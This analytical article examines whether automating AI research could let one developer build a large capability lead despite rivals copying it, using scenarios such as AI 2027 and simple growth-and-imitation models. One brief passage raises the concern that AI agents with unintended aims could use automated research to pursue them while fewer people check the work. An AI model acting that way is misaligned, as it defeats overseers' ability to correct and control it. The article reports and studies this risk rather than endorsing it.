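# Whether automated AI research could reopen a large frontier lead despite fast following

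## What are a frontier lead and automated AI research?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Most are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data and can hold a conversation, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. A developer has a frontier lead when its best system is more capable than anyone else's. Recent leads have been short because rivals have usually matched the best public models within months.

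Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing new AI systems. Frontier developers already use their own models this way, and some plan to hand over much more of the work. If better AI speeds up the development of even better AI, the first developer to automate might improve its models faster than others can copy them, reopening a large lead.

### How developers build a frontier model

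A researcher first proposes a change to the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), training data or training method, and tests it on small models because a full-size test would cost too much. Changes that work go into a large training run. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge dataset as software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.

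Real projects are less orderly than this. The research group Epoch AI chose not to sort its list of more than sixty AI research tasks by training stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages, and that "pre-training plus post-training" is too simple a picture of how training now works.

All of this uses people, data and computing power ("compute"), but each step uses them in different proportions. Pre-training needs a great deal of compute and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while preparing the data and some later training take a lot of human labour, for instance to label examples. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles among technical staff. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments,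 interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. The roles overlap, but AI systems could take over much of the engineering well before they can be trusted to choose what to try.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% was experimental compute, used for testing ideas and for training that never fed directly into a public product. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. These proportions matter for copying because a follower who learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments that the leader ran and discarded.

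### Lag and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far ahead a leader is. The lag is the calendar time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's systems are than the follower's on the same date. People often treat the two as one quantity, but when the speed of progress changes, the capability gap can grow or shrink while the lag stays the same.

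Software progress is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, data and methods, with computing hardware held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues measure it as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. By their figures, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The estimates of yearly progress they collect run from 1.5-fold at small scale to threefold for pre-training alone, and reach tenfold for the whole development process.

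If a follower has the same hardware as the leader but lags by three months, it uses the methods the leader had three months ago. The gap between them is whatever the leader has gained since then. If the leader's efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, the gap is a factor of *g* to the power *L*.

| Leader's pace of software progress | Gap at a three-month lag |
|---|---|
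| 3 times a year | Follower needs about 1.3 times the leader's compute to match it |
| 10 times a year | About 1.8 times |
| Ten times as fast as the first row | About 16 times |

The last row is hypothetical. At that speed three months would hold what used to take two and a half years. The follower's lag has not changed by a day, and its disadvantage has gone from slight to very large. (A sixteenfold gain in efficiency does not make a model sixteen times as capable in any everyday sense. How much capability it buys is a separate empirical matter.)

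Published comparisons mostly report lag, because release dates are easy to compare. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading models with downloadable weights did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such figures cover only released models. Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen the gap between the best public systems and those inside the companies, in which case a lead might grow for some time before outsiders could measure it.

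### Fast following

Fast following means matching the leader's results soon after they appear, by copying its advances, learning from them or repeating them independently. It depends partly on leakage, the passage of a developer's discoveries to its rivals. Discoveries can leak when researchers publish papers or change employers, or when thieves steal files. Competitors also learn from a product on the market that a certain result is possible.

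Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Customers can use a closed model only through an app or a programming interface, and the weights stay on the company's machines.

Closed weights do not stop a rival from distilling a stronger model, which means asking it a large number of questions and training another model to produce similar answers. The most valuable outputs are often chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes people collecting questions, reasoning and answers together at scale as training data. Hostile distillation is hard to detect because the same techniques have harmless uses.

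Rivals can match software progress more easily than hardware because software progress consists largely of information. A rival that learns a better training method can use it at once, but it has to obtain more chips to match the leader's hardware.

### Assistance, full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Writers often call AI that builds AI "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but they use the term for at least three different situations. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, uses it for a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. AISI's *Technical primer* likewise applies it to full automation of the process. Cunningham and colleagues found that some other writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, while others use it for feedback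 or acceleration whether or not people remain involved.

One form is assistance, in which AI systems do part of the work and people direct it. Epoch AI grades AI's contribution to each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still leads most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. OpenAI's targets fall along this range. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI writes that people still set the research priorities and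 decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

AI research is fully automated when AI systems drive the entire process, including choosing what to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements on its own that are at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost, but they note that companies might still employ people after that because adoption is slow or regulation requires it. The degree of automation also doesn't determine how much control people keep. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publicly reporting the share of research done by AI separately from how well people oversee the company's AI agents.

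Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up because AI improves AI, without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Suppose a developer's algorithms become twice as efficient while its staff and hardware stay the same. If the absolute improvement it makes each month also doubles, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If the monthly improvement more than doubles, the percentage rate rises and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles, the percentage rate falls and progress slows. Economists express this relationship as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency is greater than one, counting every way that efficiency contributes to new improvements.

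Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. The easy ideas may run out, or automated researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In one scenario in Toner and colleagues' report, called a "fizzle", AI does more and more of the research but capabilities level off fairly early. Epoch AI points out that an acceleration could also begin well before full automation, since even partial automation can speed researchers up considerably.

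A company can gain a lead without self-sustaining acceleration. If automation made its research five times faster and then gave no further speedup, the company would still pull away from rivals that lacked the automation. But if every company accelerated at the same time, none would gain on the others in calendar time, however large the acceleration.

### From Good's argument to the GPT-4 lead

The idea of a runaway feedback loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk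 who later tried to put the argument in economic terms, notes that many people have since questioned it. Cunningham and colleagues think the argument is weak because a machine's ability to design a better machine does not show that each round of improvement will be as easy as the last. They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which a model predicts infinite capabilities in finite time, though most writers use the phrase for any very rapid self-improvement.

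In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead of its competitors that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. This would take far more than having the best model. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the book run by Katja Grace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage while it alone possessed atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942 than a few bombs could inflict. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive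 advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

OpenAI seemed to be well ahead for a while after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. For much of the following year, many observers ranked the model above anything a competitor offered to the public. By the spring of 2024, Google and Anthropic both had models of a similar standard on the market. People who ask whether automation could "reopen" a large lead have this one in mind.

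The question is whether a developer that automates most or all of its AI research before its rivals would widen its capability lead, and whether the lead would stay wide while the rivals copy its discoveries and automate their own research. There is no agreed threshold for a "large" lead. At the pace of recent years, a lag of about a year would be a reasonable one. At a much faster pace, developers might make as much progress in a few weeks, so even a short lag could leave rivals far behind.

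The answer matters because of two risks, misalignment and concentration of power. Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and cannot correct. Participants in the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report worried that such aims could arise by accident in training, or that a malicious actor could plant them. They also worried that AI agents might then use automated research to further those aims while fewer people were checking the work. Power-concentration risk is the risk that a person, company or state uses AI to gain power that no one else can check. An AI system that nobody else could match would create this risk even if it obeyed its owner perfectly.

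## Why might a developer that automates its research pull away?

A company that has trained a capable AI researcher could gain a large new lead because it can run as many copies as its chips allow, without having to find human recruits, outbid rivals for them or wait while they learn the job. Those copies could then build a better AI researcher. The company could keep that one for itself, sell weaker models to the public and spend the revenue on more chips.

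### Copying the researchers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells this as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind it. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-3 that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies at once, which *AI 2027* estimates is equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times normal speed.

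Research speeds up by much less than programming does, because the other parts of the job become bottlenecks. AI 2027 uses a multiplier to compare OpenBrain's progress on algorithms with what it would achieve without AI. Agent-3 raises the multiplier only to 4, which means the company does four weeks' worth of research in a week.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person and thinks about fifty times as fast, so the copies do as much raw thinking as 15 million people. Research speeds up only about 50-fold, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Even in a scenario of very rapid acceleration, then, extra labour brings far less than a proportional gain in speed. OpenBrain would still leave behind any rival that relied on human researchers, since it would make a year's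 worth of ordinary progress every week.

### Improving the researchers

In the story, copying alone would give OpenBrain one large jump, but its advantage keeps growing because each generation of AI helps build the next.

| Date in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain's best research system | Multiplier on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, an assistant that needs careful management | 1.5 |
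| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Further improved systems | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 |

In one method behind these gains, OpenBrain spends extra compute to get better work out of a model than it would normally produce, for instance by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach the same results without the extra compute, and repeats the process with that model. Developers have used early versions of this method for years on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The scenario assumes that models also become good at judging work that has no simple right answer,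 such as a research plan.

AI 2027 predicts that this will not go on indefinitely. In its example, a developer suddenly reaches a multiplier of 100. The cost of training a model like GPT-4, which had been halving every year, then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the developer runs out of possible improvements. The multiplier also leaves out hardware, so when OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as before, its overall AI progress is only about five times as fast.

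*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, so its numbers are guesses. Lifland said in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

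Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that AI could greatly speed up research without learning to choose good research questions. According to Anthropic, major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its Claude models are already good at this work, so if people set the direction and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research than before. Anthropic calls the result "compounding acceleration", even on what it considers a conservative reading of its evidence.

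Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the speedup from partly automating research, because the slowest part of a job eventually determines how fast the whole job can go. If people still did 5% of the work at their old speed, research could become at most twenty times as fast, however good Claude was at the other 95%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned the same law in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel had asked why, if AI made programmers so much more productive, no company had a lasting advantage and the leading developers seemed to swap places every few months. Amodei replied that the effect had only just become large enough to matter. He estimated that AI coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the gain to keep snowballing. If he is right, close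 competition up to early 2026 is only weak evidence against his theory, because a 5% advantage is too small to notice. But because the effect was so recent, there was also little evidence for the theory yet.

### Keeping the best model in-house

Amodei said another reason the companies were still level was that some of Anthropic's competitors were using its models for their own programming. A developer could prevent this by not selling its best research model. Rivals would then have to do their research with a weaker model and would have no outputs from the best one to distill.

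In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research and releases nothing comparable until July 2027, when its American competitors begin to approach the level it reached in January. It then sells Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking whether real companies would behave this way. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced programming and research systems for internal use, out of public view.

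Opinion looks more divided in the paper's breakdown of answers about models that could speed up AI research. Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a more qualified answer, such as that it would vary by company.

The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants pointed out that a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make research the better use of it. In favor of release, participants in ten interviews thought that companies would need the revenue or would have to impress their investors. A startup founder said that AI companies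 "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that holding a model back is expensive.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They looked for people who had published on automated research or presented at workshops on related subjects, and found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude helped sort the answers into them. The interviews show that many people who think about automated research expect this kind of secrecy, but not how common that view is among AI researchers generally or what a company would do when it had such a model.

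### Turning revenue into compute

A developer with the best products can usually earn more and spend the money on chips for training and experiments. This partly conflicts with keeping its best model secret, since a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. Selling a weaker version, as OpenBrain does, partly avoids this conflict, but it works only if the weaker version is still better than competitors' best models.

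Even a very successful company can't turn revenue into compute immediately. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was around $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. But building or reserving data centres takes a year or two, so the company has to order them before it knows what it will earn. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less compute than his own forecasts of AI progress might seem to justify.

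In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a similar process between two competing economies. The leader has better AI, so it can use it more widely. It learns from that use how to improve the technology, and it spends the profits on more hardware. But the follower benefits as technology spreads, and the leader's investments take time to have an effect. Sytsma calls the leader's position a "decisive economic advantage" when these feedbacks widen the gap and leave the follower less and less able to compete.

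Nobody knows how strong each effect would be, so Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations. The follower caught up in some, but in others even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance. This sometimes happened without AI improving AI at all, because learning from use and reinvesting the profits were enough. A company might therefore build a lasting lead even if automated research disappoints. The simulations don't establish which outcome is more likely. They also assume that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that it stays under control, and they describe whole economies, which have far more resources to reinvest than one company.

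### How much of a lead?

The mechanisms above could produce anything from a few extra months of lead to permanent dominance, and people who argue that a lead would compound disagree on how far it would go. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers the most extreme outcome, a decisive strategic advantage. One project is most likely to gain such an advantage if AI improves very quickly after "crossover", when a system starts contributing more to its own improvement than the outside world does. Katja Grace pointed out in her reading group on the book that most of the improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. A project would therefore have little chance to pull away until its own AI was doing most of the work of improving itself.

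In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI progress sped up gradually and many projects took part. He started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

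In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, because each project can use all public discoveries as well as its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries has the most to work with, so it makes new ones slightly faster than the project in second place. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, since people and institutions would stay much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build an atomic bomb. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

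Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, a strong wind is in effect pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the delay becomes much shorter. He still thought that a single corporation might win if it did a large share of the important research itself, and suggested that 30% would probably be enough.

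In *AI 2027*, the capability gap also grows a great deal while the lag in time hardly changes. OpenBrain's American competitors approach its January model in July, which puts them about six months behind, no further than when the story began. But by the scenario's multipliers, OpenBrain has made more than two years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in those six months.

In August 2027, China's leading developer is only two months behind OpenBrain, but its multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. Although it has stolen a copy of Agent-2, it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much compute. In this case, the lag itself is likely to increase.

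Amodei made a more cautious argument about countries in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, and that if export controls kept China from getting that many, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether their lead would last, but because AI can help make smarter AI, he saw a possibility that it "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He expected several American companies to have enough chips, so they could still compete closely with one another during a long American lead. Amodei was arguing for restrictions on his company's Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat his argument with some care.

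### The dominance doctrine

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe the strongest form of the argument, which they call the "dominance doctrine". They do not endorse it, and they warn that a race based on it could end in disaster. According to the doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most or all AI research, so human expertise will no longer limit progress. Shortages of compute or energy might slow progress for a while, but AI could help overcome them, for example by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The pace of progress would then depend only on how good the best AI systems were at research. The developer with the best systems would improve fastest, so even a small initial lead would grow at an accelerating rate and become impossible to overcome.

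The paper quotes Amodei's essay and an Anthropic pitch to investors as examples of this belief. In the pitch, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This hasn't happened in the public market, where rivals have continued to match the best models within months. The paper also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few months could be decisive if there were a rapid intelligence explosion. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wrote about what might happen under certain conditions, so the claim that a gap can only grow is stronger than what either of them wrote.

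The claim depends on several premises. The feedback from better AI to faster research has to be strong and stay strong as the easy improvements run out. Even strong feedback doesn't guarantee a longer lag, as the example of the two cars shows. If progress levelled off, as *AI 2027* predicts it eventually will for any one set of methods, followers could catch up while the leader was stuck. Leakage also has to be weak. In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants doubted that a company could protect its advantage at all, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries independently.

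Third, the leader needs enough compute to run its AI researchers and their experiments, and followers must not be able to make up for weaker methods by buying more chips. Finally, outsiders must be unable to stop the leader or help its rivals. Participants in seven interviews thought that a government might prevent a company from keeping such a model to itself, and one predicted that "the FBI would raid them". A government could also make the lead larger. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. Timing could matter as much as the choice of policy. In Sytsma's simulations, followers gained much more by acting while the gap was small, and once AI was rapidly improving itself, they could usually do little.

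## When does a head start grow, and when does it shrink?

According to the dominance doctrine, once AI systems do the research, a lead can only grow. Two small models, which use invented round numbers for illustration, show when that would be true. In the first, two developers work in isolation, so the lead depends only on their resources and on how strongly better AI speeds up further research. In the second, the follower can copy the leader.

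### Two developers in isolation

Let *A* be the level of a developer's AI, for instance its algorithmic efficiency. It improves according to this equation:

dA/dt = c × A^φ

The left-hand side is the speed of improvement. The constant *c* stands for everything outside the AI, such as staff and chips. The exponent φ (phi) is roughly the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when *A* rises by 1%, so acceleration is self-sustaining when φ is greater than 1.

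If both developers have the same *c* and φ, the lag never changes. The speed of improvement depends only on the current level, so the follower advances from each level exactly as the leader did, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars.

What happens to the capability gap depends on φ. Suppose the leader starts at 2, the follower starts at 1, and *c* is 1.

- With φ = 0.5, the leader is at about 41 and the follower at 36 by time 10. The ratio between them has fallen from 2 to about 1.14, and it keeps falling towards 1.
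- With φ = 1, both grow exponentially and the ratio stays at 2.
- With φ = 1.5, the leader is at about 23 and the follower at 4 by time 1. The ratio has risen to about 5.8 and is still rising.

In all three cases the follower is exactly as late as it was at the start. The ratio measures how much the leader has grown during the lag, so it rises when the leader's percentage growth rate rises and falls when that rate falls. (The absolute difference can behave differently. With φ = 0.5 it grows from 1 to about 5 even as the ratio shrinks.)

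Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times as large. But if each country's growth rate rises as its economy gets larger, the ratio between them increases.

A scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how large the effect could be. Gan, an economist, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A rival following the same path six months later would be less than halfway along when the leader finished.

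### What automation does to the exponent

Automating research can raise φ, and a standard model from growth economics shows by how much. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the version in which people do the research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number produces less than twice as much. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ is 1 − β, which is below 1 because β is positive.

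If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available for research multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so *L* rises whenever *A* does. Substituting this into the equation gives φ = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent, so φ exceeds 1 only if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ were 0.5 and β were 0.3, automation would raise φ from 0.7 to 1.2, and a constant lag would turn into a widening gap. With the same λ and a β of 0.8, φ would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. Progress would be much faster than before, but the ratio between leader and follower would still shrink.

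When φ is above 1, the equation has *A* reaching infinity at a definite date. In the example with φ = 1.5, the leader gets there at time 1.41 and the follower at time 2. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation might describe part of the path well, but some limit would take over before that date. A widening gap requires only that the growth rate keep rising. Ord's example is a speed proportional to *A* × log(*A*), which makes *A* grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. He also lists the widening gap among the dangers of AI self-improvement, because it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely even if the rival were only a few months behind.

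### More compute for one side

The lag stays constant only if both developers have the same *c*. Suppose they start level but the leader's *c* is twice as large. The follower then takes twice as long to reach any given level, whatever the value of φ, so its lag grows by half a year every year. The capability ratio still depends on φ. With φ = 0.5, it never exceeds 4, even though the lag keeps growing. With φ = 1, it grows without limit. With φ = 1.5, the leader's capability goes to infinity before the follower's reaches 4.

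Extra resources can also let a follower catch up, but they may not be enough when acceleration is self-sustaining. If the leader again starts at 2 and the follower at 1, but the follower's *c* is 20% larger, the follower catches up at about time 4.1 when φ is 0.5 and at about time 3.5 when φ is 1. When φ is 1.5, it never catches up, because the leader's growth becomes infinite first. To catch up in that case, the follower would need a *c* more than 41% larger than the leader's.

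Raising *c* by a given percentage usually takes a larger percentage increase in compute. In Ord's equation, *c* is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. Gan assumes an exponent of one half, so a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed at a given level of capability. On that assumption, the 20% advantage would take 44% more compute.

### Letting the follower copy

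Real developers can copy one another, so the second model adds imitation. It holds each developer's own pace fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. One unit of progress is what the leader achieved in a year before it automated its research.

The leader advances at rate *g*. The follower advances at rate *f* through its own research, plus *k* times the gap between them, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. A small gap therefore grows, and a large one shrinks, until both developers move at the same speed, where *g* = *f* + *k* × gap. The steady gap is then (*g* − *f*)/*k*, and dividing it by *g* gives the follower's lag in time.

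Before automation, let *g* be 1, *f* be 0.6 and *k* be 1.6 a year. The gap is then 0.4/1.6, or a quarter of a year's progress, and the lag is three months.

| Situation | *g* | *f* | *k* | Steady gap, in years of old progress | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 3 months |
| Only the leader speeds up fivefold | 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.75 | 6.6 months |
| Both speed up fivefold | 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 3 months |
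| Both speed up fivefold, and so does imitation | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 | Under 3 weeks |

When only the leader automates, its capability lead becomes eleven times as large, although the lag little more than doubles. If the follower automates too, the lag returns to three months, but those three months now contain five times as much progress. The capability lead returns to its original size only if copying speeds up as much as research does. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on leakage, and in particular on whether AI would also make rivals faster at discovering and reproducing the leader's work.

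With *k* at 1.6 a year, the gap takes about five months to move halfway to its new level. Suppose the leader automates first and the follower does so six months later. By then the gap has grown from 0.25 to about 1.6 years of progress at the old pace, while the lag has risen only from 3 months to 3.9. The gap then falls back towards 1.25. The brief monopoly on automated research here widens the lead temporarily, and most of what remains comes from the faster pace that both developers now share.

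A steady gap also requires steady rates. If both developers' own pace doubled every year, with the follower's always at 60% of the leader's and *k* unchanged, the gap would double every year too. The lag would settle at a little over two months, and someone who tracked only the lag would think the race was getting closer.

### A published version of the imitation model

Gan uses the same kind of model to study what happens if a leading country slows down or pauses. The formula for the steady gap is the same except for the symbols. It implies that a leader can slow down and stay ahead indefinitely as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, because copying contributes nothing once the follower has caught up. If the leader progresses more slowly than that, it eventually loses its lead, unless it reaches the end of the race first.

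Gan also separates the lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower passed it. The catch-up time is longer because once the leader stops producing new ideas to copy, the follower uses up the existing ones and has to rely more and more on its own research. In the pre-automation example above, the lag is 3 months and the catch-up time is about 3.8 months. In Gan's main scenario, the lag is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months.

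To match those two figures, Gan's follower has to close 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, and copying has to account for 81% of its progress at the start. (The *k* of 1.6 a year assumed above is about 13% a month.) Gan derived these percentages from the two time figures, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and not from measurements of real developers. Small changes in the time figures also change the percentages considerably. In a simpler version without acceleration and with a catch-up time of twelve months, copying would provide 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, but only 58% if it were eight.

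The source of the follower's progress matters because copying helps less as the follower catches up, while its own research doesn't fade. In Gan's calculations, if the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind, has as much research compute as the leader and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Growth in compute has a similar effect over time. If both countries pause for two years but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months to 5.7. Neither the gap nor the lag on a given day is enough to show how secure a lead is.

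### Is it really copying?

Followers can catch up without copying anyone. In the first model, when φ is below 1, the ratio between two developers shrinks even if they never learn from each other, because the leader reaches the harder problems first. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports some evidence for this explanation. It compares developers' new models with the models they replaced and with the best rival models. Developers improved most in the capabilities where they lagged. But after accounting for the quality of a developer's own previous model, the paper found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model. It suggests that diminishing returns may allow weaker models to catch up, though the data can't establish the cause.

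If followers have kept up mainly because progress gets harder near the frontier, the leader could widen its lead by automating research, provided that the resulting feedback was strong enough to overcome that difficulty. If they have kept up by copying, they could continue to do so after the leader automated, as long as the leader's discoveries still reached them.

The illustrative model keeps *k* fixed, but copying may also become easier or harder as the gap grows. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) extends an older model in which poorer countries catch up by adopting the leader's technology. In one version, a country with too little capital can improve its productivity more slowly than the leader does, and so fall further behind despite having more to copy. An AI developer without enough chips or skilled staff to use the leader's methods might be in the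 same position. Sytsma considers the opposite case, where followers catch up more forcefully as the gap widens. A gap that would otherwise grow without limit would then be very large but finite.

### Feedback against imitation

Combining the two models shows how strong feedback must be to outweigh copying. In the combined model, both developers have the same *c* and φ, and the follower copies at rate *k*. While the gap is small, feedback widens it in percentage terms at a rate of (φ − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the current growth rate of *A*, and copying closes it at rate *k*. The capability ratio therefore grows only if (φ − 1) × *r* is greater than *k*.

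With φ at 1.5 and *k* at 1.6, *r* has to exceed 3.2, so efficiency must be growing about 25-fold a year. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected is tenfold a year, and at that pace the follower would still close the gap. If the rate of copying were halved, however, fivefold growth would be enough for the leader to pull away. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore widens the gap only if it is fast compared with imitation. Since acceleration raises *r*, a shrinking lead could later start to grow without a new breakthrough or better secrecy.

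In this combined model, the lag always shrinks, even when the ratio is growing. At any given level, the follower improves as fast as the leader did at that level, and it also gains from copying. For the lag to grow too, the leader would need an advantage in *c*, such as more chips, or would have to automate earlier than its rival.

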